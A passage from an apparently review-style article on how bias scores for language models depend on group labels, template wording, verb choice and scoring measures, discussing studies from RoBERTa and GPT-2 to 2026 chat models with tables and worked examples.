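The usual test compares the last two rows, which show no difference. The error rate with either race label is more than double that in the first row. The second row shows that most of this increase would occur with any unexpected detail, leaving about one point that could be due to race.

A sentence without a group label describes a mixture of people, not only White people, and the mixture depends on the noun and the training data, as the example of the company presidents showed. Kohankhaki and colleagues make the same point. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled scores measures the effect of adding a label, but the difference between "a cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" does not measure how differently a model treats White and Black people.

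Other comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual phrasing | Labels that modify the same noun equally often in the training text | The gap disappears |
| Negative contexts | Labels that are equally frequent but occur in more and less negative passages | The gap follows the tone of the passages |
| The label word | "White", "Caucasian" and "European American" | The gap changes with the word |
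| Unfavourable treatment | White names or other cues, with no label | The gap remains |

The NS-Prompts set is large enough for a version of the first comparison. It contains 4,440 job descriptions with the White label, and some jobs must follow "White" more often than others in the training text. If "White farmer" is fairly common there and "White cartoonist" is very rare, the phrasing explanation predicts more errors for the cartoonist. A researcher could check this by counting phrases in a public text collection, without training a new model.

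Kohankhaki and colleagues think that proving the markedness explanation would require training a model from scratch on text that labels all groups consistently, which they left for later because of the cost. Further training an existing model on such text, as other researchers did to test bias scores, would be cheaper. If the gap for White then shrank while the tone of the passages stayed the same, markedness would be a much stronger explanation.

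### Labels in newer models

The newest models in Kohankhaki and colleagues' experiments date from 2024. Studies from 2026 have tested group labels on later models, but with different tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would make the same errors on sentences that contain the label "White".

One of them, *From Minds to Models* (2026), has an unlabelled control. It measured the sentiment of 378 responses from three GPT models on a scale from −1 to 1. Responses averaged 0.35 without a label, 0.45 for "African American" and 0.60 for "European", the highest score. Six of the eight labels scored above the control. This is the opposite of Gopher's result, where the unlabelled prompts scored higher than "White" and "Black". Each average is based on only 42 responses with a wide spread, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.45 could easily be chance. A more important difference from Gopher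 is that the study used "European" instead of "White". "European" suggests a continent and its cultures, and writers use it in many passages that have nothing to do with racism. The result therefore fits the idea that the choice of label matters, but it doesn't show how the models respond to "White".

Labels also separate groups more than names do. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* describes an experiment in which three models, including GPT-5.2, gave health, salary and legal advice. The researchers placed a note about the user before each question, such as "User is a Black male" or "User name is Tyrone", and recorded how it changed the answers compared with no note. The changes for Black and White users were almost identical when the note gave a name (a correlation of about 0.99) but less similar when it gave an explicit label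 (about 0.89). In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. A tester who used only labels could therefore report a racial gap that a tester who used only names would not find.

Models are less sensitive to labels in medical cases. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on descriptions of patients in pain. A label or a name indicated each patient's race and sex. The researchers compared each patient with a White man in the same case, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in estimated pain were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

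The other patients' pain scores did not differ from the White man's, which suggests that the label "White" had no strong effect of its own. But every patient had a stated identity, so an effect of mentioning any race at all would have cancelled out, as it nearly did in the Gopher comparison.

An explicit label can also make the comparison obvious to the model. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. When the claimants visibly differed in race or gender, the typical model split the money equally in every case. When the claimants also had different stories, which made the comparison less obvious, it did so in only 2% of the cases that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average gaps were still small, at $121 for race and $102 for gender, and their direction changed from task to task.

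Naming the group can also increase measured bias, even though similar wording led models to split money equally. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word association test, in which models match words with groups, to measure attitudes to Straattaal, a Dutch street language that draws on several immigrant languages. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. When the prompt named the language varieties and the ethnic background of the names in the test, scores rose by about 0.36 on average. The rise was particularly clear in the larger models, whose scores came close to 1.

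## Rewording experiments: the same swap in a changed sentence

In a rewording experiment, researchers keep the demographic terms, reword the rest of the sentence without changing its meaning, and check whether the bias score changes. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel angry" and "[PERSON] is feeling angry due to the situation" describe the same event, so a test for gender bias should give about the same result with either.

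The gap between the groups should hold when the sentence is reworded, even if the scores change. Suppose a model rates the emotion in the first sentence at 0.60 for "he" and 0.64 for "she", and in the second at 0.50 and 0.54. Both ratings are lower in the second sentence, but the gap is still 0.04, so the conclusion stands. If the second sentence gets 0.50 and 0.45 instead, the gap has changed direction, and the result depends on which sentence the tester wrote.

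### Four tasks with one model

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 90 rewordings of 14 templates from published bias tests. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, used synonyms, or added punctuation or a few words. A small group of specialists reviewed the rewordings and decided by majority vote which to keep. The model tested was RoBERTa, from 2019.

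For sentiment analysis, the researchers used seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. With six of them, RoBERTa gave sentences about men a significantly higher probability of being positive, and with the seventh there was no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion about bias.

That is a third of the rewordings, but only one of them reversed the direction of the bias. The other 12 changed whether a template's difference was significant, which can happen with a small change in the gap. Of all 40 rewordings for this model and task, 28 favoured men, 11 showed no significant difference and one favoured women.

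The results for natural language inference were less consistent. In this task, the model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", the right answer is always neutral, because the first sentence doesn't reveal the person's gender. Seshadri and colleagues subtracted the share of neutral answers for male words from the share for female words. With the original active sentences, the gap was −0.114, so RoBERTa was right 11.4 percentage points less often when the second sentence contained a female word. With passive sentences ("A bagel was bought by a doctor"), the gap was 0.175, so RoBERTa was right 17.5 points more often with a female word.

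The paper also reports that rewording reduced the average gap by 75%, to 0.028. But the standard deviation of the gap across the three rewordings was 0.171, so the average is small mainly because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

The results varied most for word prediction. For this task, the researchers counted how many personality traits RoBERTa linked more strongly with men, using Kurita and colleagues' corrected score, which subtracts the model's general preference for "he" or "she".

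| Template | Positive traits linked with men | Negative traits linked with men |
|---|---|---|
| [PERSON] is [TRAIT] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [PERSON] was [TRAIT] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [PERSON] can be described as [TRAIT] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

If the model held a stereotype that men have better or worse characters, its scores would differ between positive and negative traits. In each row, the two figures are less than 5 points apart, while changing the template moves both by more than 60 points. The score therefore depended much more on the template than on any stereotype. Kurita and colleagues also got similar results for positive and negative traits in their own test of BERT. Their correction evidently doesn't remove a preference that depends on the sentence.

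The percentages may exaggerate the size of that preference. They reflect only whether each trait's score is above or below zero, so if most scores were close to zero, a slight shift could change the sign of many of them.

In toxicity detection, rewording the test sentences lowered the measured bias for one kind of error and raised it for the other. The researchers compared the error rate for each identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with the overall rate and added up the differences. The total fell from 7.69 to 5.78 for harmless sentences that the model wrongly labelled toxic, but rose from 1.22 to 2.77 for toxic sentences that it missed.

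### Does rewording change which model looks best?

Developers use bias scores to choose between models, so rewording that shifted every model's score equally would do little harm. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) tested whether rewording also changes how the models rank, using five models on each of two published test sets.

The first set was Winogender, where the score is the flip rate, or how often a system's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". A higher score means more bias. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must pay on time in future. The researchers added a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the engineer or the client, added an adjective such as "cruel", or replaced a word with a synonym. Changing "warned" to "cautioned" in one sentence removed the apparent bias of a system built on SpanBERT.

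| Winogender version (higher = more bias) | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83% | 5.83% | 16.66% | 15.41% | 9.16% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.50% | 5.50% | 14.75% | 23.50% | 10.08% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.33% | 8.00% | 15.00% | 15.75% | 8.83% |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.92% | 5.37% | 15.57% | 25.45% | 9.75% |
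| Synonyms | 7.92% | 7.50% | 17.92% | 15.83% | 12.08% |

The large UnifiedQA model changed most, from 15.41% to 25.45% when an adjective followed the occupation ("the engineer, who was cruel, …"). The paper describes this as a decrease in bias, but on its scale the change is an increase.

Rewording also changed the ranking of several models with similar scores. SpanBERT scored lower than Longformer on the original sentences but higher when a clause followed the other person. The large differences remained, with the two larger UnifiedQA models scoring higher than the other three in every version.

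Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. The original set has only 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.83% to 7.92% with synonyms is a change of only five pairs, from 14 to 19, which is weak evidence of a real effect. The 10-point jump for UnifiedQA large is much harder to attribute to chance.

The second set, BiasNLI, contains about two million inference pairs like the one about the doctor and the bagel. Its score is the percentage of correct neutral answers, so a higher score means less bias, unlike in the first set.

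| BiasNLI version (higher = less bias) | ALBERT | ELMo-based model | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.81% | 41.64% | 15.25% | 16.81% | 51.32% |
| Added clause | 60.85% | 40.43% | 30.26% | 15.69% | 60.84% |
| Negated verb | 45.76% | 13.40% | 20.04% | 10.45% | 62.63% |

Changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences of each pair lowered the ELMo-based model's score from 41.64% to 13.40%, taking it from far above RoBERTa base to below it. Lower scores on this scale mean more bias, so the model's measured bias increased, although Selvam and colleagues write that negation reduced it.

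The increase may be unrelated to gender. BiasNLI counts every answer other than "neutral" as a sign of bias, whether the second sentence contains "man" or "woman". A model that processes "not" incorrectly would therefore score worse even if it made as many mistakes with one word as with the other. Seshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting one gender's figure from the other's.

Selvam and colleagues also tested changing only the list of occupations, not the sentences. They drew a random 10% of the 164 occupations, about 16 words, and repeated this 100 times. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo-based model varied so much that their ranges overlapped and their ranking depended on the draw. The scores varied less with samples of 25% or 50%.

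### Sentences with almost no content

Some testers try to make the bias score reflect only the word in the slot by using templates with hardly any meaning, such as "This is the ___". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) checked whether such templates give consistent results. They measured the gender bias of 20 random sets of professions with several templates, then calculated how well the results of each pair of templates correlated. The bias score compared a language model's internal representations of sentences.

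Across 20 sets of professions, the correlation between bias measured with "This is the ___" and with "That is the ___" was only 0.55. It was −0.07 for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", even though they contain the same words. For "It is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" it was −0.48, so sets that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 sets, but interchangeable templates should have produced correlations close to 1.

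The scoring method caused part of the disagreement. Delobelle and colleagues had used a representation of the whole sentence, which also reflects the words around the slot. When they used only the representation of the inserted word, the first correlation rose to 0.97 and the second to 0.47.

### Unstable scores and real bias

RoBERTa made more mistakes with female words in active sentences and more with male words in passive ones. Both differences are real and could affect people, since users write both kinds of sentence, so these experiments don't show that the models had no bias. But it is unsafe to treat the result for one template as a property of the model.

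A stable score doesn't prove bias either. The demographic terms keep their frequency and token length in every version, so rewording the rest of the sentence can't rule out frequency or length as causes.

Some rewordings also change the meaning, so a different response from the model may be correct. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their versions "need not be semantically equivalent". One of their rewordings turns a person who "found herself" in a situation into one who "is managing" it, which suggests that she is coping. Selvam and colleagues changed a dental hygienist's advice from flossing against gum disease to brushing against cavities. Their list of added adjectives includes "beautiful" and "aggressive", which may themselves suggest one gender. Even close synonyms can have different associations, which experiments that vary the verb examine directly.

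Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, checked meaning more strictly when they rewrote CrowS-Pairs sentences in a more formal or informal style. They kept a rewrite only if three people all agreed that it meant the same as the original, and had the others corrected. An informal style still lowered the bias score of the 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 8.33%, so altered meaning is unlikely to explain all of the instability.

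Another of their examples is less convincing. GPT-2 gave a sentence claiming that Latinos are only good for manual labour a score 7% higher than the same sentence about Asians. After the researchers put "It's important to acknowledge that:" in front of both, the sentence about Asians scored 11% higher. Zhao and colleagues treat the prefix as neutral, but it presents the stereotype as a fact. Both preferences were also slight, so a small change in the scores could reverse them.

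### Are newer chat models more stable?

Tests of chat models usually put a question or an instruction around the test sentence, and researchers have mostly varied this surrounding text. Their results show how much a bias score depends on the surrounding prompt, but not whether the gap between two swapped terms remains when the sentence itself is reworded.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open models, the newest from 2024, on the BBQ question set. In one item, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers measured how far each model leaned towards the stereotyped answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. They repeated the test with ten prompts that differed only in the instructions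 and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters.

For gender, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.5 points for Llama2-7B to 21.8 for an instruction-trained version of Gemma2-2B. Adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced Gemma's gap to 1.8 points but increased Mistral-7B's from 11.7 to 20.3. Nearly 30% of model pairs switched order between the two prompts whose rankings differed most, compared with about 12% between the two whose rankings differed least.

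Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They showed each model 200 stereotyped statements and asked in five ways whether it agreed, for example "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" In 17.1% of cases, the model's answer switched between yes and no at least once.

Much of this variation occurs even when the wording stays the same. Chat models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers also repeated one question three times, using a smaller set of statements. The answer changed in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% when they used three different wordings. Rewording therefore added about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.5 points in the main analysis, but the interval included zero in one of the stricter analyses.

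The overall share of stereotypes that a model endorsed still varied across the five wordings, by 6.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 10 for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of models was steadier. Four wordings each put at most 3.6% of model pairs in a different order from the combined results, and the fifth reordered 14.3%. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, such as choosing the more natural of two sentences, 9 of the 28 model pairs changed order at least once.

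Step-by-step reasoning makes the scores more consistent, but not always fairer. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, ran several recent open models with 54 versions of the same prompt. Scores varied less between versions when the models reasoned before answering, so a tester who reported only that variation would have counted the reasoning as an improvement. But when a model had to choose between two people, reasoning often strengthened its preference. In scenarios that offered someone an advantage, Llama-3.1-70B favoured women by 0.24 without reasoning and by 0.77 with it, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it judged each person separately, the gap was close to zero with or without reasoning.

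A prompt can also signal that it is a test of gender bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models what word came to mind for a physical attribute such as long hair, and then what "gendered pronoun" came to mind. Across several such tasks, prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test instructions led the models to favour "they" more and "he" less. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published tests, the bias scores shifted and in some cases reversed. Asking for a pronoun is a different request from asking for a word, so a different answer is not necessarily inconsistent. But the results show that a score from an obvious test may not predict what a model does in ordinary use.

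Rewording also affects results on tests that don't measure bias. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, although their ranking stayed largely the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this kind of sensitivity to scoring methods. Those that compare probabilities or accept only one exact answer can mark a correct response wrong because of its phrasing, and results varied much less when another language model graded the answers. Many bias tests also compare probabilities, so some of their instability may have the same source.

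### Many templates and a reported spread

The usual remedy is to use many templates and report how much the results vary. If the templates were a random sample of possible wordings, the uncertainty of their average would be

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of templates. For positive traits, Seshadri and colleagues' four word-prediction rewordings had an average of 52.5% and a standard deviation of 34.5 points. The standard error is therefore about 17 points, too large to say whether the model linked most of these traits with men or with women. With 100 equally varied templates it would be about 3.5 points.

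Gan and colleagues tested how much it helps to vary the templates when the number of questions is fixed. They calculated each model's average score over 360 templates, which differed in task, role and tone as well as wording, and then estimated that average from only 200 answers. If all 200 answers came from one template, the estimate was off by an average of 10.63 points and put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. If they came from random combinations of statements and templates, the error fell to 1.86 points and the share of misordered pairs to 4.8%. The 360-template average is only a reference point, since a different set of templates would have a different average.

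In *CALM*, Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) built a large test set by taking 224 texts from 16 existing datasets, rather than writing templates, and replacing the names with ones associated with different genders and ethnic groups. When they added clauses and adjectives and used synonyms, as Selvam and colleagues had done, the bias scores of five models rose by less than 10% and the models' ranking stayed the same. OPT-2.7B, for example, went from 11.3 to 12.4.

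This stability comes partly from the way CALM calculates the score. For each template, it takes the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, then averages these differences. None of them can be negative, so a template that favours women and one that favours men both raise the score. Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy averaged across all the templates differed between groups by no more than 3%. The score reliably measures how much a model's accuracy varies with the names, but not whether any group is consistently worse off.

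Reporting the direction of the gap for each template would preserve that information. In Seshadri and colleagues' sentiment results, 28 rewordings favoured men, one favoured women and 11 showed no significant difference. Neither a single template nor the count of 13 changed verdicts would show this consistent tendency. Gao and Kreiss recommend reporting the range of results across prompts, but a range tends to widen as testers add prompts, so ranges are comparable only between tests with similar numbers of prompts. Testers can also use the spread between wordings as a baseline for the effect of the demographic swap, as Yang and colleagues do in their paraphrase test.

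## Predicate choice: experiments that vary the verb

Selvam and colleagues made one system's apparent gender bias disappear by changing "warned" to "cautioned". Such a small edit can matter because verbs themselves have gender associations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) placed 6,198 verbs on a scale from female to male in 12 language models. Verbs leaned male in all 12 models, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, and were 0.29 standard deviations more male than nouns for things. Among verbs of communication, "crying" and "whisper" were near the female end, and "justify" and "vindicate" were near the male end.

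These are small average differences between isolated words. In a sentence, the verb and the connecting word after it ("that" or "because") also affect whether a pronoun is likely to come next and which person it would refer to.

### Replacing the occupation with "person"

Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, tested several sizes of GPT-2. They filled 17 templates, such as "The [OCCUPATION] said that" and "The [OCCUPATION] drove because", with a long list of occupations. They scored bias on each prompt as |P(he) − P(she)|, the absolute difference between the probability that the next word was "he" and the probability that it was "she".

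If occupational stereotypes caused the gap, it should mostly disappear when the sentence no longer names an occupation. The researchers tested this by replacing the occupation with "person" in one version and deleting it in another.

| GPT-2 version | Average gap with occupation | With "person" | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 |
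| Medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 |

With "person" in place of an occupation, GPT-2 small's average absolute gap fell from 0.164 to 0.126, so about three-quarters of it remained. The difference gives only a lower limit on the effect of occupations, because an absolute gap ignores direction. Occupations moved the gap by at least 0.038 on average and possibly by much more. Suppose "he" leads by 0.30 for a mechanic, "she" leads by 0.10 for a nurse, and "he" leads by 0.10 for a person. The average absolute gap for the two occupations is 0.20, which is only 0.10 more than the gap for "person", even though each occupation moved the gap by 0.20, in opposite directions.

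The gap that remains with "person" also has several possible sources. GPT-2 assigned male pronouns a higher probability than female ones even at the start of a text with no prompt, and the verb may have widened or narrowed that difference. The version with an empty slot is harder to interpret. "The said that" is ungrammatical, so the gap may have shrunk because pronouns became less likely overall.

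### Templates and Wikipedia sentences

Alnegheimish and colleagues suspected that such short sentences give a model too little information about the occupation, so it uses its default pronoun. For comparison, they made prompts from Wikipedia's descriptions of occupations, starting from a list of 893. One reads "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". They shortened each sentence, replaced other words that revealed the occupation, and added a connecting word that a pronoun could follow, preferably "where". These prompts averaged 16 words, compared with 4 for the templates.

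The average gap was smaller with the Wikipedia prompts, between 0.038 and 0.060 depending on the model, compared with 0.142 to 0.175 with the templates. The researchers estimated how strongly individual words influenced the prediction. In GPT-2 small, the last word of a template had more influence than the occupation (0.430 against 0.357), but with the Wikipedia prompts the occupation had more influence than the last word (0.199 against 0.116). In the other three model sizes they checked, the occupation had more influence with both kinds of prompt.

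The researchers conclude that templates tend to measure the model's default behaviour and that natural sentences are better for testing. The smaller gap weakly supports this. A pronoun may be less likely after "where" than after "because", which would shrink the gap even if the model preferred "he" just as strongly. It is also unclear whether the remaining gap comes from the occupation. When "person" replaced the occupation in the Wikipedia prompts, the gap stayed at 0.042 in GPT-2 medium and rose from 0.038 to 0.050 in GPT-2 large.

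### Absolute gaps and ratios

The results for individual templates show how much the choice of measure matters. Alnegheimish and colleagues report two figures for each template, averaged over the occupations: the absolute gap and the ratio of P(he) to P(she). Together these give a rough estimate of how likely either pronoun was. If t is the combined probability of "he" and "she" and r is the ratio between them, then

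gap = t · (r − 1) / (r + 1)

The last column of the table gives the solution of this equation for t. The results are approximate because an average of ratios is not the same as a ratio of averages.

| Template | Gap | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Estimated probability of either pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The … wanted that | 0.006 | 1.98 | 2% |
| The … desired that | 0.040 | 2.37 | 10% |
| The … yelled that | 0.100 | 2.27 | 26% |
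| The … yelled because | 0.136 | 2.18 | 37% |
| The … cried because | 0.083 | 1.52 | 40% |
| The … drove because | 0.266 | 4.00 | 44% |

"Drove because" is 44 times as biased as "wanted that" when measured by the absolute gap, but the preference for "he" is only twice as strong when measured by the ratio. Most of the difference arises because a pronoun was about 24 times as likely after "drove because". "Wanted that" is an awkward way to begin a clause, so GPT-2 assigned more probability to other words there.

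The two measures can rank templates in opposite orders. "Cried because" has a gap almost 14 times that of "wanted that", but its ratio is lower, so the model's choice between the pronouns was closer to even.

Alnegheimish and colleagues illustrate the effect of the verb with "desired" and "wanted", arguing that "desired" yields a higher bias because it is the more powerful and masculine word. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" is nearly seven times as large after "desired that" as after "wanted that", but the model was also more than five times as likely to predict either pronoun there. When the model chose one of the two pronouns, it would choose "he" about 70% of the time after "desired that" and 66% after "wanted that". A difference of that size, from one template per verb, is little evidence that "desired" is a masculine verb.

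The connecting word has a similar effect. The researchers note that templates ending in "because" show more bias than those ending in "that", with average gaps of 0.167 and 0.064. The average ratios are much closer, at 2.5 and 2.3. "Yelled" is the only verb used with both endings, and its gap is larger with "because" but its ratio is slightly smaller.

Some verbs still differ when judged by the ratio. The model would choose "he" about 80 times in 100 after "drove because" and 60 times after "cried because". The occupations and the connecting word are the same in both templates, so the difference must come from the verb. This difference also fits Guilbeault and Desikan's finding that "crying" is near the female end of their scale. A tester who used only "drove" would report a much stronger male preference than one who used only "cried", even with the same model and occupations.

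The ratio has its own weakness when both pronouns are very unlikely, as after "wanted that", because it then compares two tiny probabilities that may have no effect on the text a model writes. Reporting the ratio with the pronouns' combined probability avoids both problems.

This matters more when a prompt makes "they" more likely, as some of Gao and Kreiss's prompts did. Suppose one prompt gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20, and another gives them 0.20 and 0.10 because "they" has become more likely. The gap has halved, but "he" is still twice as likely as "she".

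### When the rest of the sentence favours "her"

Removing the occupation doesn't always leave a preference for the male pronoun. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, used ChatGPT to generate 837 sentences that combine an occupation, an object and a verb, and had three people correct them. In one sentence, "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]", GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2 model) gave "him" 47% of the two pronouns' combined probability. When "Someone" replaced "The chef", that share fell to 35%. Across all the sentences, the male share fell from 51% to 40%.

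The researchers take this as evidence that objects and verbs have gender biases too, but grammar could explain part of it more simply. After "crafted by", a left-to-right model may predict "her" as the start of "her grandmother", where the male equivalent would be "his", not "him". "Her" therefore gets probability from two uses and "him" from only one. Placing the pronoun in a position that takes "he" or "she", or adding the probability of "his" to that of "him", would remove this advantage.

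Sabir and Sharma also report that action verbs lean male and object nouns lean female. They calculated this by adjusting GPT-2's probabilities with word vectors, but the male share for verbs was 55% with one set of vectors and 46% with another. For a newer model, GPT-4o, they report a male share of 72% on the sentences with occupations, but that figure does not separate the verb's effect from the occupation's.

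### Verbs that point to one of two people

Many test sentences mention two people, and the verb can determine which one a pronoun refers to. Most readers would continue "John frightened Mary because" with a reason about John, such as "he was so terrifying", but "John admired Mary because" with a reason about Mary. The verb suggests who caused the event, an effect linguists call implicit causality.

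Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, found the effect in the English versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", BERT gave "he" a probability of 0.01 and "she" 0.97. "She" was more probable mainly because the woman was the person admired, but a tester who saw only this sentence might conclude that BERT strongly favors female pronouns.

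The remedy is to use every verb with the two people in both orders, as Davis and van Schijndel did. The invented numbers below show how this separates the two preferences.

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Log-odds of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man admired the woman because | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| The woman admired the man because | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 |

The average of the log-odds is 0.35, a preference for "he" of about 1.4 to 1. Half the difference between them is 2.43, a preference of about 11 to 1 for whoever is the object of "admired". The first sentence alone would have suggested an 8 to 1 preference for "she", even though the model slightly prefers "he".

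The verb is only part of the reason models prefer the object. In *John praised Mary because he*, Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021) tested six models with 305 verbs, using 200 combinations of names and gender order for each. BERT and a medium-sized GPT-2 chose the object with nearly every verb, perhaps because it is the person mentioned last. The verb still affected the preferences of all six models to some extent. The correlation between their preferences and those of human readers ranged from 0.22 for the two GPT models to 0.72 for ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words.

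The experiment also helps explain the large gaps in Alnegheimish and colleagues' "because" templates. When people completed such two-person sentences, they began with "he" or "she" 94.2% of the time. In the four models that predict words, one of these pronouns was the most likely next word in at least 99% of cases. A connecting word that makes pronouns this likely allows a large absolute gap.

Swapping the order of the nouns is not enough if the verb affects men and women differently. Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, tested GPT-2 on 6,888 prompts that combined 246 verbs with 14 pairs of nouns such as "man" and "woman", in both orders. The model generally chose the pronoun that the verb suggested. But when a woman was the subject of a verb like "frightened", which should have made "she" more likely, GPT-2 did no better than chance. The statistical analysis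 confirmed that the effect of the verb depended on the subject's gender. A single average over all the verbs would hide this difference, so testers should also report the result for each type of verb.

Following the verb is normal language use. *HLB* (2024), a benchmark of how closely models' language use resembles people's, includes sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because" for this reason. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) reports that each of the newer models tested showed the effect with at least one type of prompt, but that its strength varied with the model and the prompt and did not match the effect in people.

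### Verbs that imply power

A verb such as "guide" or "instruct" can also suggest that its subject has more authority than its object. Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, tested whether language models associate men with the more powerful role. They planned to use such models to analyse Indian divorce cases and wanted to know whether the models would distort the results.

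For each verb, the researchers compared two sentences with the doer missing:

- "A ___ guides a woman", where they recorded the probability of "man"
- "A ___ guides a man", where they recorded the probability of "woman"

BERT gave "man" a probability of 0.71 and "woman" 0.36 with "guide", compared with 0.20 and 0.16 with "inspire". The ratios also differ, at about 2.0 and 1.25, so BERT's preference for a male doer was stronger with "guide". The researchers then repeated the test with the receiver missing ("A woman guides a ___" and "A man guides a ___").

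The table gives the average difference between the two probabilities, where a positive number favours "man". The researchers used 1,222 verbs that give the doer more power and ten verbs for mistreatment, such as "beat", "cheat" and "torture".

| Verbs and missing person | BERT | RoBERTa | Megatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power verbs, doer | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Power verbs, receiver | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
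| Mistreatment, doer | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Mistreatment, receiver | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

All three models strongly favoured men as doers but hardly distinguished between men and women as receivers. This could happen if the models associated men with power, or if they preferred "man" at the start of a sentence, whatever the verb. The results for mistreatment do not show which explanation is right, because a person who beats or tortures someone also has power over the victim.

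Dutta and colleagues report no comparison with verbs that give the doer less power, such as "obeys". If "man" also led by 0.32 in "A ___ obeys a woman", the preference would have nothing to do with power. The contrast between doer and receiver also depends on absolute gaps. After "A man guides a", a model may give more probability to "child" or "group". If "man" and "woman" are both unlikely, the gap between them will be small even when one is much more likely than the other.

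### Reversing the predicate

A similar comparison can improve substitution tests in general. The tester changes the group and also reverses the predicate, which gives four sentences instead of two. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* proposes this design and gives the example of men and women as "better leaders" and "worse leaders". The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | "better" | "worse" | Ratio of "better" to "worse" |
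|---|---|---|---|
| Men are ___ leaders | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Women are ___ leaders | 0.06 | 0.015 | 4 |
| Ratio of men to women | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

A tester who used only the first row, as StereoSet does, would find "better" six times as likely as "worse" for men and count this as a preference for the stereotype that men are good leaders. But "better" is also four times as likely as "worse" for women, perhaps because it is the more common word. A tester who used only the "better" column would find the word twice as likely for men as for women. But "worse" is also more likely for men, so part of that difference does not come from an association between men and good leadership.

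The figure in the bottom right corner removes both effects. The preference for "better" over "worse" is 1.5 times as strong for men as for women. Statisticians call this an interaction, because it measures how far the effect of one change depends on the other. The paper expresses it as a difference between two logarithms:

f = log [P(better | men) / P(worse | men)] − log [P(better | women) / P(worse | women)]

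Here f = log 6 − log 4 = 0.41. A score of zero would mean that the model preferred "better" equally strongly for both groups. Anything that makes "better" more likely by the same factor for both groups cancels out, as does anything that raises the probability of both adjectives equally for one group. The design therefore controls for the frequency of the adjectives and for the group term's effect on the probability of adjectives in general. Kurita and colleagues' correction for prior probability has the same aim, but takes its baseline from a sentence with the informative words hidden rather than, as here, from a complete sentence with the opposite meaning.

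### What the four-sentence test found

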